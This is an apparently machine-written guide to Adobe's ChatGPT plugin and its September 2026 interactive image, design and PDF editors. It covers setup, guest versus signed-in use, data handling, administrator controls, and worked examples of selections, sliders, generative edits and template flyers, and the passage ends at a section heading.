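# Adobe's interactive image, design and PDF editors in ChatGPT

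## The Adobe plugin and what the September 2026 update added

The Adobe plugin for ChatGPT gives the assistant access to more than 70 of Adobe's tools, so people can edit photos, designs, videos and PDFs without leaving the conversation. On 29 September 2026, Adobe added interactive editors, which are side panels in the ChatGPT window where users can change an image, design or PDF by hand, for instance by brushing over part of a photo or retyping a sentence. Before that, people used the plugin mainly through prompts. Now they can alternate between prompts and manual edits, and the conversation and the editor share information about the file and the edits so far.

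The editors come from three Adobe products. Photoshop, released in 1990, is Adobe's professional image editor, which photographers and designers use to retouch and combine pictures. Adobe Express is a lighter design program for people without design training, who start from a template and fill in the text and pictures of a poster, invitation or social media post. Acrobat is for reading, editing and organizing documents in PDF, the fixed-layout format that Adobe released in 1993.

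Photos, designs and PDFs are all awkward to edit by description alone. An ordinary image file stores a photo as a grid of pixels, without marking which ones belong to, say, a coffee cup. Before Photoshop can brighten only the cup, a person or a program has to mark out its area, which designers call a selection or mask. A design in Express already consists of separate text boxes and pictures, but asking for one to move "a little further left" may not put it where the user wants it. In a PDF, the same phrase may occur on ten pages when only one of them needs changing. Pointing is often quicker than describing, which is the basic reason for putting an editor next to a chat.

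### Plugins, tool calls and MCP

A ChatGPT plugin is a package that users add to connect the assistant with outside software. OpenAI's page for the Adobe plugin lists an app, which connects ChatGPT to Adobe's tools, and seven skills, which are sets of instructions the assistant follows for recurring kinds of jobs. The skills include batch photo editing, portrait retouching and designing from a template.

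The language model behind ChatGPT uses Photoshop through tool calls because it cannot move the sliders itself. A tool call is a structured request to an outside program that names a tool and supplies the values it needs, such as "adjust brightness on this image". Adobe's software carries out the request and returns the result to the conversation.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a chat assistant find and call tools run by another company. Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, introduced it in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud Apps* (2026). A company that describes its tools in the MCP format can offer them to any assistant that supports the standard, with much less work than building a separate connection for each.

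On 18 June 2026, Adobe announced that it was taking its tools beyond ChatGPT to Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Slack (Adobe, 2026).

### From three apps to one plugin

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside apps in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Now Lets Users Edit Images With Adobe Photoshop* (2025). Adobe followed on 10 December with separate apps for Photoshop, Express and Acrobat. Users opened an app by typing its name and then an instruction, for example asking Adobe Photoshop to blur the background of a picture. The apps were free to ChatGPT users worldwide, who numbered 800 million a week according to Adobe (2025).

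With these early apps, people could use Photoshop to adjust a specific part of an image, change brightness, contrast and exposure, and apply effects such as Glitch and Glow. They could use Express to browse templates, fill in the text, swap the pictures and animate the result. Acrobat let them edit PDFs in the chat, extract text and tables, merge and compress files, and redact sensitive details. Adobe also noted that Photoshop's brightness and contrast sliders appeared in the chat, so users did not have to rely on words alone.

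They were still reduced versions of the full programs. Bloomberg noted that image editing came "with some limitations". The Whistler's *OpenAI Adds Adobe Photoshop, Acrobat, Other Tools To ChatGPT* reported that the Photoshop app could remove objects but lacked Generative Fill, which uses an AI model to paint new content into a selected area.

On 6 August 2026 Adobe combined the three apps in a single plugin and added tools from its other products. The plugin drew on over 70 tools from across the company's range, including Premiere for video, Lightroom for photo collections, Illustrator and InDesign for professional design, and Firefly, Adobe's studio for AI-generated media. It worked in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent product for general work, and Codex, its agent product for programming. People could start as guests but had to sign in to use the generative features.

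The August plugin let users describe the result they wanted and chose the tool for them, whereas in December they had to choose between Photoshop and Express themselves. Deepti Pradeep, Adobe's Senior Director of Agentic AI, gave this as the goal in a pre-release interview with techtiff, *ChatGPT Just Put Adobe to Work*. Adobe's examples were large jobs, such as applying one look to a set of campaign photos, cutting a long video down to a highlight reel, or turning a spreadsheet into a catalog or a batch of event badges. Adobe (2026) told users on a help page updated on 11 September that the new plugin had replaced the separate Photoshop one, so guides written for the December apps may no longer match what people find in ChatGPT.

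The August release did not emphasize fine control by hand. Adobe said that anyone who wanted advanced editing or "pixel-level precision" could continue in the full Adobe applications. For instance, it suggested batch editing a set of product photos in ChatGPT and then opening the best one in Photoshop to work on it with layers and masks. A user with one small thing to fix in a nearly finished picture had to write another prompt, which might not work, or switch programs.

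### What was new on 29 September 2026

The interactive editors fill part of that gap. *Adobe ChatGPT plugin gets interactive editing*, Stout's 1 October report for the film and video site RedShark, describes how they work. The user opens an image in the side panel and selects an object or brushes over an area. The user then asks ChatGPT to make a change there with the Adobe plugin, and fine-tunes the result with controls that appear in the panel. The controls depend on the edit. For example, a request to change an object's color brings up color controls that affect only that object.

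In Adobe's launch-day post, Pradeep gives the example of a photo of a latte with a stray napkin on the table. The user brushes over the napkin and asks ChatGPT to remove it, then brushes over the cup and asks for more brightness and contrast, and sliders for both appear. The request gets the picture roughly right, and the user can then use the sliders to set the amounts, which are hard to specify in a sentence.

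PDFs open in their own side panel with Acrobat tools, where the user can revise text or highlight a passage and then send it back to ChatGPT as context. In Stout's example, someone highlights the paragraph on payment terms in a freelance contract and asks for the other sections about payments or invoicing to be highlighted too.

Photoshop's sliders and some PDF editing had been in ChatGPT since December 2025. The September 2026 update added the ability to apply the controls to a selection that the user makes by hand, and to keep those edits available to the conversation. gen-ai.news' *Adobe Announces More Interactive Editing Controls Are Coming for its Plugin* (2026), an early report, instead presented sliders for hue, saturation and contrast as the core of the update. The table compares the releases by the features that Adobe announced or that Stout reported.

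| | Three apps (December 2025) | One plugin (August 2026) | Interactive editors (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selecting part of an image** | Adjusting a specific part; no brush announced | No brush announced | By brush or by picking out an object |
| **Image controls** | Sliders, including brightness and contrast | Wider range of photo tools, including edits to whole sets | Sliders that suit the edit and apply to the selection |
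| **Designs** | Templates; new text and pictures; animation | Templates with interactive previews; new copy and colors | Editing in a side panel |
| **PDFs** | Editing, merging and redacting in the chat | Also new PDFs from spreadsheets and other data | Revising and highlighting text in place |
| **Edits flowing back into the chat** | Not announced | Not announced | Yes, without a new upload or explanation |

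The December app could already limit an adjustment to part of an image, though Adobe did not explain at the time how users selected that part. The brush and the link between the selection and the sliders are clearer additions in the September 2026 update. Stout reports that Photoshop and Express power the image and design editors, but the gain for designs is harder to judge because the report's two worked examples involve a photo and a contract.

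Adobe timed the release to coincide with DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it was a minor item. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) counted more than 20 major announcements, and *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) listed 25. The five that mattered most to Shipper, in *Vibe Check* (2026), were agents called Dots that keep working over time, a shared workspace with its own office programs, plugin extensions (which let developers build full apps inside ChatGPT), the use of a ChatGPT subscription in other companies' products, and a new developer service called the Decisions API. Adobe's editors were not among them, and gen-ai.news called the update a "relatively quiet" side announcement. The potential audience was still large, as OpenAI now reported 1.2 billion weekly users, 50% more than the figure Adobe had cited for ChatGPT in December.

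### Rollout and later changes

By 1 October the editors were rolling out worldwide on what Stout calls "ChatGPT web and app", which may not include phones. Adobe had used almost the same words for the August plugin, and Android Authority's *Stop jumping between Adobe apps with this new ChatGPT plugin* (2026) reported that it was available at first only on the web and in the desktop app. The three December apps all ran on iOS from the start, but only Express ran on Android. Anyone planning to edit on a phone may want to check first that the side panel opens there.

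Adobe's tools were also available outside ChatGPT. A week before DevDay, Adobe had brought tools to Google's Gemini and expanded what it offered in Claude, and it had recently adopted the single-plugin arrangement in Claude and Slack as well. Gen-ai.news reports that Adobe plans further improvements on those two platforms but gives no date.

On 10 November 2026, at its annual Adobe MAX conference, Adobe (2026) previewed local MCP integrations, a second way for outside assistants to use its software. These will let an AI agent work in the copy of Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere or After Effects on the user's own computer and change the project file directly. Layers and other components stay editable, and the user can take over by hand at any moment. *어도비, 챗GPT·클로드로 포토샵 파일 직접 고친다…2027년 초 비공개 베타부터* (송, 2026) names ChatGPT and Claude as assistants that will be able to do this.

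The local integrations do not replace the side panels. EconoTimes describes them as an addition to Adobe's separate effort to put its tools into other companies' assistants, and Adobe does not plan to start a private beta until early 2027. So in December 2026, the plugin is still the way for most people to use Adobe's tools in ChatGPT. The plugin may change, since Adobe said in August that it would keep adding tools and capabilities as it learned how people used it.

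## Adding the plugin, signing in and granting access

Users add the Adobe plugin from the plugin directory inside ChatGPT, and they can start without an Adobe account. Adobe gives roughly these steps:

1. In ChatGPT on the web or in the desktop app, select **Plugins** in the left sidebar.
2. Search for Adobe, or look in the Creativity category, and select **Install plugin**.
3. On the sign-in screen, log in to an Adobe account or continue as a guest.
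4. Select **Try in chat**, or start a new chat.
5. Type **@Adobe** and pick Adobe from the menu that appears. The **+** button leads to the same choice.
6. Attach the image, design or PDF and describe the change.

The directory also has a separate Adobe Express plugin, which OpenAI lists as a related product, so it helps to check the name before installing. According to Android Authority, the right entry in August read "Adobe Design, combine, and edit".

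Adobe's written steps end with attaching the file. Neither Stout nor Adobe, in its setup instructions, mentions a button for opening the interactive editor in the side panel. If the panel does not appear, a sensible first try is to ask ChatGPT to open the file in Adobe's editor.

Typing @Adobe is optional once the plugin is installed. ChatGPT uses installed plugins by itself when they suit the request, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. Choosing Adobe explicitly still helps, because ChatGPT can also create and edit images without Adobe, and the user may not notice which software it used. In some Codex tasks, instead of typing @Adobe, the user opens **Sources**, selects **Use plugins** and picks Adobe.

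Typing the plugin's name does nothing useful unless the plugin is installed, and ChatGPT may not flag the problem. In a test shown in Scrimba's *How to Install and Use a ChatGPT Plugin*, ChatGPT treated a missing plugin's name as an ordinary word and answered in prose, with no error message. Asking "What tools are available in Adobe?", a question Adobe suggests, is also a quick way to check the connection.

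### Where the plugin runs

Adobe lists the plugin as supported in ChatGPT on the web and in ChatGPT Work and Codex on the desktop. 9to5Mac reported in August that it also worked in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The browser is probably the simplest place to start for someone who only wants to fix a photo.

On a computer, Adobe recommends version 143 or later of Chrome or Edge, or Safari 26 or later on a Mac. Windows users need Windows 10 or later. Adobe asks Mac users for macOS 18.2 or later, which looks like a mistake, since Apple went from macOS 15 straight to macOS 26. Chromebooks need 8 GB of memory and an Intel Core i3 processor or better. Adobe last updated this list on 11 September, before the interactive editors came out, so the side panel may have higher requirements.

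Support on phones is less certain. Adobe does not include them in its list, although the plugin directory opens on mobile and voice conversations gained plugin support on iOS and Android on 23 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. OpenAI warns that some tools and interactive views work only on certain devices, so a phone user might be able to send Adobe a prompt but not open the side panel. Adobe also says in its FAQ on these connections that richer visual workflows depend on each chat platform's support for MCP interfaces.

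The plugin supports only English. Adobe also excludes regions where its trade-compliance rules apply, but it does not name them on the help page.

### Guest or signed in

Users make their first real choice at the sign-in screen. The table lists what Adobe promises each kind of user. The usage limits shown are for Adobe's similar connector for Claude, because Adobe does not describe the limits for ChatGPT.

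| | Guest | Signed in with an Adobe account |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools available** | A broad set | More tools and skills |
| **Generative features** | No | Yes |
| **Creative Cloud files** | No access | ChatGPT can search and use them |
| **Saved work** | No storage; work does not carry over to later sessions | Storage, and work carries over |
| **Usage limits** | No figure for ChatGPT | No figure for ChatGPT; higher than for guests in Claude |

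Creative Cloud, Adobe's subscription service for its creative programs, includes online storage. A user who signs in can ask for all the beach photos in a Creative Cloud folder, for example, without uploading them one by one.

A guest should be able to make simple adjustments such as cropping or changing brightness. It is less clear whether a guest can remove the napkin from the latte photo, because the software has to generate the piece of table underneath, and Adobe does not list which tools count as generative. In Claude, the tools that need an account include Generative Expand, which extends a picture past its edges, and the video tools, according to Adobe's *FAQ & support*. Guests should download anything they want to keep before they leave the conversation.

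People who start as guests can sign in later. In Claude, they do this by disconnecting and reconnecting the Adobe connector, logging in and starting a new chat. The same method will probably work in ChatGPT, where users can disconnect and reconnect accounts through the Apps or Plugins page.

### What is free and what costs money

An Adobe account is free, and Adobe lists generative tools and storage among its benefits. The plugin directory is available on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one. Someone without a paid subscription to either service can therefore expect to do some editing, although OpenAI notes that access to a particular plugin can depend on the plan.

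Adobe says some capabilities may require an eligible Adobe subscription, but it does not specify which ones in ChatGPT. Neither Adobe's product page nor OpenAI's listing for the plugin gives a price, a number of free edits or a daily limit.

Adobe usually limits generative work with generative credits, which its *Generative credits FAQ* compares to tokens that people use to make images, video and audio in programs such as Photoshop and Firefly. Each plan's credits reset monthly, and unused ones do not roll over, according to Adobe's *Generative credits access and use*. In Adobe's own programs, everyone can see the premium features, but people whose plan does not cover them meet a paywall when they try to use one. Adobe's help page for the ChatGPT plugin does not mention credits, so subscribers who ration theirs may want to check their balance before and after a generative edit.

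Work and Codex usage counts against an allowance that depends on the ChatGPT plan, so a long editing session could use up that allowance even if Adobe's tools are still available.

### What each company receives

Opening a file in the editor involves both OpenAI and Adobe. OpenAI receives the conversation, the files the user attaches to it, and any passage the user highlights in the PDF editor and sends back to the chat. Adobe's software does the editing, so Adobe needs the material being edited and the instructions in the tool call. The language model does not necessarily read everything the two companies receive.

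Installing the plugin and connecting an Adobe account are separate steps. When ChatGPT asks to connect an account, OpenAI advises users to choose the right one and read the requested permissions before approving. This matters most for people with both personal and work Adobe accounts, because the choice determines which account's files ChatGPT can access. The plugin can use only the permissions the user has granted to that connection.

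By default, OpenAI does not train its models on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces, including information that ChatGPT gets through connected apps, according to its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. That promise does not cover personal plans, so people on those plans may want to check the data controls in their ChatGPT settings.

Anything that appears in the chat follows the retention rules for that conversation and workspace. Adobe's terms on storage, processing and privacy cover whatever is sent to Adobe. A company that has arranged for OpenAI to store its data in the EU cannot assume that files sent to Adobe will stay there. OpenAI also doesn't promise that deleting a chat will delete a copy held by Adobe.

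Adobe's help page for the plugin does not cover how long Adobe keeps a file that a guest has opened, whether the user can delete it, or whether Adobe may use it to improve its products. Adobe's general privacy policy and terms of use may answer these questions. This may not matter much for a holiday photo, but with a client's contract it is safer to treat opening the file as uploading it to both Adobe and OpenAI, and to read both companies' terms first.

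### Controls for workplace administrators

In a managed ChatGPT workspace, an administrator may have to turn the plugin on before anyone can use it. OpenAI enables apps by default in Business workspaces. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, new plugins and apps are generally off until an administrator turns them on. Since 8 October 2026, administrators in Enterprise and Edu workspaces have also been able to set plugin access by role, so they could give the Adobe plugin only to a design team.

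The plugin and the Adobe app inside it have separate access settings. An employee who has the plugin installed still can't edit anything if the administrator has blocked the app.

Administrators can also decide when ChatGPT must ask for approval. OpenAI offers up to four settings, depending on the workspace and the app:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads information from the app or makes a change.
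- **Allow read actions:** ChatGPT can read without asking but asks before it makes a change.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** ChatGPT goes ahead with actions that it classes as low-risk. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- **Allow all actions:** ChatGPT does not ask. OpenAI warns of elevated risk and leaves this option out of the standard workspace-wide menu.

OpenAI does not say whether sending a file to Adobe for editing counts as low-risk. Since ChatGPT can call an installed plugin without an @ mention, "Always ask" is the safer choice for teams that handle confidential documents.

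For some apps, administrators can also block actions that the developer adds later. This would be useful for the Adobe app because Adobe plans to keep adding tools, but OpenAI does not specify whether the app has this control.

Preventing employees from connecting a company Adobe account to a personal ChatGPT account is harder. OpenAI can block this for certain apps at an Enterprise customer's request, but its list of supported apps includes the design program Figma and not Adobe. Administrators may have to use Adobe's Admin Console instead, where they can control which outside apps work with the organization's Adobe accounts, as Adobe's *Add or revoke an app integration* describes. Before relying on this setting, they should test that it covers the ChatGPT plugin.

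Eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces can also log requests to apps and the apps' responses. The logs' coverage varies by app, so a company that needs an audit trail should confirm what they include for Adobe.

### When setup fails

Several faults look alike to the user, and the wording on the screen is often the best way to tell them apart. The table draws on the messages OpenAI lists and on Adobe's help pages.

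| What the user sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary written answer and no edit | ChatGPT did not call the plugin | Install it, then pick Adobe from the @ menu |
| "Disabled by admin" | The workspace, the user's role or the Adobe app inside the plugin blocks access | Ask the administrator to check all three |
| "Admin approval required" | The administrator has not approved the plugin or its app | Ask for a review |
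| "Not available on your plan" | The ChatGPT plan does not include the app | Check the plan's requirements and which account is active |
| An old Photoshop plugin, or a guide that refers to one | Adobe has replaced it | Connect the new Adobe plugin |
| No Adobe entry in the directory | Region, plan or workspace settings | Check each; in Codex, allow up to six hours for changes to show |
| Adobe responds, but no side panel opens | The device or browser may not support it | Use a recommended browser on a computer |
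| A sign-in request or paywall | The tool needs an Adobe account, a paid plan or more credits | Sign in, check the balance or choose a non-generative edit |

Uploads and saves can still fail after a successful setup. In Claude, both the assistant and Adobe limit file size, and Adobe suggests converting a very large image, such as a TIFF, to a high-quality JPEG. Adobe also cannot save a finished file to Creative Cloud from Claude if the user's storage is full. File size and storage are worth checking in ChatGPT too when an upload fails or a saved file is missing.

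## Editing images and designs with prompts, selections and sliders

Adobe's latte photo is a good first exercise in the interactive editor because it involves two very different kinds of edit. To remove the napkin, the software must generate the piece of table underneath, while brightening the cup only involves recalculating pixels that the camera recorded. The difference matters in practice because generated and recalculated pixels go wrong in different ways.

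### The latte photo, step by step

The user attaches the photo and opens it in the side panel, which ChatGPT may offer without being asked. In its instructions for the portrait retouching skill, Adobe (2026) mentions an interactive editing widget, probably the same editor, that the assistant normally offers for a single image. Adobe turns this offer off for portrait retouching, even when the user attaches only one picture, because the skill is meant for batches. Someone who asks ChatGPT to "retouch this portrait" and gets back a finished picture with no panel can then ask to edit the photo by hand.

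The user then marks the napkin by selecting it as an object or painting over it with the brush. Selecting it is quicker because the software finds the outline, and it works best when the object stands out clearly from its background. A white napkin on a pale table is harder to select, and the software may leave out the napkin's shadow. Pradeep's example uses the brush, which is probably better for a removal because the user can paint slightly past the napkin's edge and over the shadow, so that no white rim or stray shadow remains.

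Users can also describe an area in words instead of marking it. Adobe's *Edit with Photoshop in ChatGPT* (2025) suggests asking for a retro effect on the sky only, which leaves the software to find the sky. *Adobe for creativity Connector Risk*, a page by the security company PromptArmor about Adobe's connector for Claude, lists one tool for selecting the main subject, another for selecting whatever a prompt describes, and others for adjusting the image. If the ChatGPT plugin works the same way, a typed request to "brighten the cup" takes at least two tool calls, one to find the cup and one to brighten it. If there are two cups in the image, the first call could select the wrong one, which the user can avoid by marking the cup by hand.

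After marking the napkin, the user types "remove the napkin from the table". A prompt suits this step because there is no amount to set. The wording still matters a little. In December, Adobe advised users to be specific and, if the result contains something unwanted, to say what to leave out. If the first attempt puts a coaster where the napkin was, the user could ask for bare table with the same wood grain.

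A guest will probably have to sign in to remove an object, because removal appears to count as generative. In a tutorial for its own software, Adobe describes brushing over an unwanted object and letting Firefly fill the area.

The table is worth checking closely before going on, because a later change to the whole picture would also affect the patch, and a bad patch is easier to redo while it is the latest edit. In *Edit and finetune images with Adobe Photoshop for ChatGPT*, a post on Adobe's community forum, Srishti_Bali (2025) advised applying one change at a time and seeing its impact. That advice still holds in the side panel.

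The user next brushes over the cup in the same picture to brighten it. Painting past the edge did no harm with the napkin, but if this selection includes a strip of table, that strip will brighten too and the cup will seem to glow. Object selection may work better here, since a cup usually has a clean outline. The user also has to decide whether to include the saucer, because leaving it out can make the cup look pasted in.

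Soft edges help when editing part of an image. In July 2024, Adobe (2024) gave Photoshop a Selection Brush with opacity and hardness settings, which let a selection fade out gradually at its border, an effect called feathering. Stout does not mention these settings in the ChatGPT panel. If they are missing, the user can ask for a soft edge in the prompt or paint a little inside the outline.

Finally, the user asks ChatGPT to adjust the cup's brightness and contrast with the Adobe plugin, and sliders for both appear. The user can move a slider until the picture looks right, whereas typing "slightly brighter" and then "not that much" could take several rounds.

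The image editor shows only the controls that suit the request, so beginners don't have to search the long menus of the full Photoshop. But when a prompt is vague, the software chooses which controls to show. One of Adobe's sample prompts from December, "Make the people pop in my vacation photo", could mean more contrast, stronger color or a blurred background. Users who get the wrong sliders can name the property they want to change, such as saturation.

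### Generative edits

Removing the napkin is a generative edit. The photo doesn't show the table underneath, so an AI model fills the space with something plausible based on the surrounding wood, light and shadow. It can't recover a coffee stain that the napkin was hiding. Repeating the request usually gives a slightly different patch, which can help when the first one looks odd.

Adobe added object removal to ChatGPT in stages. A December 2025 post by Srishti_Bali listed the Remove tool, Generative Fill and Generative Expand among the reasons to continue in Photoshop itself, although The Whistler had reported that the ChatGPT app could remove objects. By March 2026, Adobe's *Edit and transform images with Photoshop for ChatGPT* listed adding and removing objects by prompt. The September editor let people mark the object by hand first.

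Marking the object should also protect the rest of the picture. Many AI image models redraw the whole picture, so small things change elsewhere even when the user asks for them to stay the same. Fast Company Middle East describes a demonstration of AI Markup, a similar feature on Photoshop's web platform, in which a user drew over pieces of fruit on a table. The software erased a pineapple, turned a pomegranate into an apple and made another item blue, while everything outside the marks stayed as it was. The ChatGPT editor is a different product, but it also starts from a marked area, so the same benefit is plausible.

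Adobe is cautious about adding generated content to portraits. By default, its portrait skill uses no generative AI, and straightening, tone, presets, blur and cropping all work on the existing photo. Where the chat platform permits generative editing, the skill may use it to clean up dust spots, sensor marks and scratches on walls, floors, sky or props, provided the fix is invisible at normal viewing size. It must never use generative editing on faces, skin, hair, bodies or clothing, and it must not remove objects. These rules apply only to this skill, and the latte example would break them, but they are a sensible guide for a photo that has to be a faithful record of a person or place.

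### Parametric adjustments, with numbers

Contrast, brightness, hue and saturation are parametric adjustments. The software calculates each pixel's new value from its existing one. The same slider setting on the same pixels always gives the same result, and no new objects appear.

In an ordinary 8-bit image, each pixel has values from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). A simple way to raise contrast by 20% is to push every value away from the middle of that range:

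out = 128 + 1.2 × (in − 128)

This formula is an illustration, not Adobe's own, which may treat very light and very dark tones more gently. A dark patch of coffee with a value of 60 lies 68 below the middle value of 128. Multiplying 68 by 1.2 gives 81.6, so the new value is 128 − 81.6 = 46.4, which rounds to 46. The table shows the results for three pixels, depending on where they lie.

| Pixel | Original value | Outside the selection | On a half-selected edge | Inside the selection |
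|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in shadow | 60 | 60 | 53 | 46 |
| Side of the cup | 150 | 150 | 152 | 154 |
| Milk foam | 230 | 230 | 240 | 250 |

The extra contrast widens the gap between the coffee and the foam from 170 to 204 inside the selection, and nothing changes outside it. The half-selected column shows feathering, which fades the adjustment out so that it leaves no hard line. The software can store a selection as a number for each pixel, from 0 for unselected to 1 for fully selected, and apply that share of the change, so a pixel at 0.5 gets half of it.

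Brightness is simpler in this kind of arithmetic. Adding 20 to each value would turn 60, 150 and 230 into 80, 170 and 250, making the cup lighter without changing the gaps between its tones.

Both adjustments can destroy detail in the lightest and darkest tones. The contrast formula above would raise a patch of foam from 240 to 262, but the scale stops at 255. Every value from 234 upward therefore becomes 255, so a patch at 240 and one at 250 end up the same flat white. Turning the contrast down later does not separate them again if the software has already saved the result. Latte art is mostly pale foam, so the foam is the part of the cup to watch while dragging the slider.

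Repeated prompts can make the problem worse. Asking for "a bit more contrast" after the first adjustment may apply a second one, and two 20% increases combine to make a 44% increase. Moving the slider back and forth normally changes a single setting. Stout does not explain how long a slider stays adjustable once the user starts another edit, so it is safest to get the amount right before moving on.

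Each pixel in a color image has a red, a green and a blue value. The contrast formula changes a coffee-brown pixel with the values 180, 120 and 60 to 190, 118 and 46. As a side effect, the brown becomes more orange. Slightly reducing the saturation, which is the strength of a color, can correct this.

Hue is a color's position on the color wheel, so a hue slider can turn a red cup green. It has no effect on a pure white or gray cup, which has no hue. The user can color such a cup with a tint or a color overlay, and PromptArmor lists tools for both in Adobe's connector for Claude. A generative edit could also recolor the cup but might change its shape or pattern.

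### Why designs are easier to correct

An Adobe Express design is easier to correct than a photo because its text boxes and pictures are separate. For a heading, the file stores the words, font, size, color and position. The program redraws the page from this information whenever something changes.

Suppose a yoga studio has a flyer with the class time printed across a photo of a beach. In the Express file, changing "6 pm" to "7 pm" means replacing one character in a text box. The program redraws the text without changing the beach behind it, because the file contains the whole photo, including the part under the letters.

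If the studio has only a JPEG of the flyer, the number 6 is just a group of pixels, and the file doesn't contain the part of the beach it covers. To change the time, software has to erase the digit, generate the sand behind it and draw a 7 in a matching style. A correction that takes a few seconds in the Express file becomes a generative edit with the usual risks. Photos inside an Express design are also flat, so removing a person from the beach would still require a generative edit.

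### Making a flyer from a template

The yoga studio flyer comes from Adobe's examples for the plugin, which suggest starting from a template, changing the text and colors, and turning the result into a PDF for print. The assistant does this by following Adobe's instructions for its template design skill. As of early September 2026, those instructions required the user to sign in, so a guest may be unable to make the flyer.

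The assistant starts by searching for a template rather than asking questions. It uses a general search term, such as "flyer" or "event poster", and saves names, dates and addresses for the text. Up to 24 templates appear in a gallery in the chat, and the user taps one. In Codex, which has no gallery, the assistant lists about ten links and marks the premium ones.

The user has to choose the template. Adobe tells the assistant never to pick one itself, even if one looks perfect or the user has already asked for a purple background. This is a good rule because the template determines most of the layout. A studio that wants to print six class times, for example, needs a template with room for a timetable, even if one with a single large heading looks better. If none of the templates fits, the user can ask for more.

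The next step is to change the text, and it helps to give the exact wording for each part, such as "Heading: Yoga on the Beach. Time: Tuesdays, 7 pm." If the user doesn't supply the wording, the assistant should ask for it. Real text is often longer than the template's sample text, so the user should recheck the layout before adjusting colors.

The user can describe the background color as "coral pink", and the assistant will convert it to a code such as #FF6F61. The three pairs of hexadecimal digits give the amounts of red, green and blue, in this case 255, 111 and 97. "Coral pink" could describe many colors, so a business with an official brand color should give the code itself. The tool may also return versions with other background colors for the user to compare.

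Pictures are harder to change. The replacement tool in Adobe's instructions changes one element at a time, generating a new picture from a description, and does not accept the user's own image. A yoga studio that wants to show its actual room would have to open the design in Express and add the photo there. Adobe's instructions list Codex as a place where the tool may work and exclude Claude, but do not mention ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It is still worth trying there, because in December Adobe suggested that ChatGPT users ask for a replacement image in an invitation.

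The assistant can then animate the design if the user's plan includes animation. It may return several versions, and the user chooses one. The PDF tool makes a static document, so the assistant gives the user a link to Express instead of a PDF for an animated design. A studio that wants both a printed flyer and an animated post should download the PDF before asking for animation.

The tool exports only the first page unless the user specifies pages, so the user should ask for all of them when exporting a longer design. Adobe deletes the temporary design document after 12 hours. Even signed-in users need to save it before then, either by opening it in Express and saving it there or by downloading the PDF. Only saving it in Express keeps the text boxes and pictures fully editable there.

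### What people can do by hand

Stout gives no example of someone changing a design by hand in the September editor. Adobe's instructions for the template skill predate that editor and mostly use prompts. The table combines both sources, and "No example" means that neither shows the step, though the editor may still allow it.

| Step | By hand | By prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Marking part of a photo | Yes, with the brush or by picking out an object | Yes, by describing the area |
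| Removing a marked object | No example | Yes |
| Adjusting brightness, contrast, hue or saturation | Yes, with sliders | Yes; the request brings up the controls |
| Choosing a design template | Yes, in the chat's gallery | Yes, by number or title |
| Changing a design's text or background color | No example | Yes |
| Replacing a picture in a design | No example | Yes, where the tool is available |
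| Moving or resizing part of a design | No example | No example |
| Animating a design | No example | Yes, then choosing a version |
| Exporting a design as a PDF | Through a download link | Yes, if it is not animated |

People would most want direct editing for jobs like moving a text box slightly to the left, but these have the least evidence of support in the ChatGPT panel. Anthropic's *Adobe*, the directory page for the Claude version, says that users can replace and resize images and refine designs "in a live editor", and the ChatGPT panel may work similarly. The quickest test is to open a design and click on a text box. If the box can't be moved, the link to Express leads to an editor where it can.

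### What goes wrong and how to spot it

Selections often spill over an edge or stop short of it. On the latte photo, spilling over leaves a bright halo on the table, and stopping short leaves a dull rim around the cup. Both are hard to see when the adjustment is small, but temporarily dragging the brightness slider all the way up makes the selection's border obvious. Hair, steam, glass and the gap inside a cup's handle need the closest look. If the edge is wrong, it is better to correct the selection than to hide the fault with a weaker adjustment.

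Invented detail is harder to catch because it is meant to look natural. The wood grain where the napkin was may repeat, bend or fail to meet the grain on either side. A shiny spoon may still reflect the napkin. The model may also have added something, such as a crumb or the edge of another plate. Errors are common in lettering, so any label or sign near the edit is worth reading carefully. Removing a napkin from a product photo is harmless, but the user should also consider whether an edit could mislead a buyer by hiding a flaw, such as a scratch on a used table.

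Changes outside the selection can be subtle, such as a different pattern in the foam or a slightly different face in the background. Switching quickly between the original and the edited version at the same size makes them easier to see. Photoshop users can also layer one version over the other and set the blend mode to Difference, which turns identical areas black. Faint speckles usually come from saving the image again as a JPEG. Clear outlines across the whole image suggest that software redrew it, possibly because ChatGPT used its own image generator instead of Adobe's tools. Starting again from the original and picking Adobe from the @ menu should help.

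A loss of resolution shows in the image's pixel dimensions. A photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels prints at about 13 by 10 inches at 300 pixels per inch, a common standard for good prints. If the edited copy is only 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, it prints at about 5 by 4 inches at the same quality. The user may have saved a preview, cropped heavily or shrunk the file before uploading it. December's Photoshop app worked with JPEG and PNG files of up to 20 MB, but Adobe's help page for the current plugin lists no limit.

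Going back to the original is better than enlarging the small copy. Photoshop's Generative Upscale can enlarge an image to 56 megapixels with one AI model and to 9 megapixels with another, according to Adobe (2025). But it adds realistic detail that the small file did not contain, so the enlarged picture is partly AI-generated throughout.

Layers can disappear when a file passes from one tool to another. For example, the skill that makes versions of an image for different social networks requires Express designs as JPEGs or PNGs, and Photoshop and Illustrator files flattened, with all their layers merged into one picture (Adobe, 2026). The resulting flyer may look identical, but users can't retype the class time in it. It is best to make all text corrections before this step and keep the layered file.

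Wrong fonts tend to appear when a design moves between programs or when a font lacks a character. A studio called Café Łódź might find the Ł shaped differently from the letters around it. A substitute font may also be wider and push the last word onto a new line. The template skill's instructions do not include a tool for changing fonts, although OpenAI lists a separate Fonts skill in the plugin. Comparing a few distinctive letters, such as a, g and R, with those in an earlier flyer will reveal most substitutions. Acrobat also lists a PDF's fonts in the document's properties.

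### A short check before export

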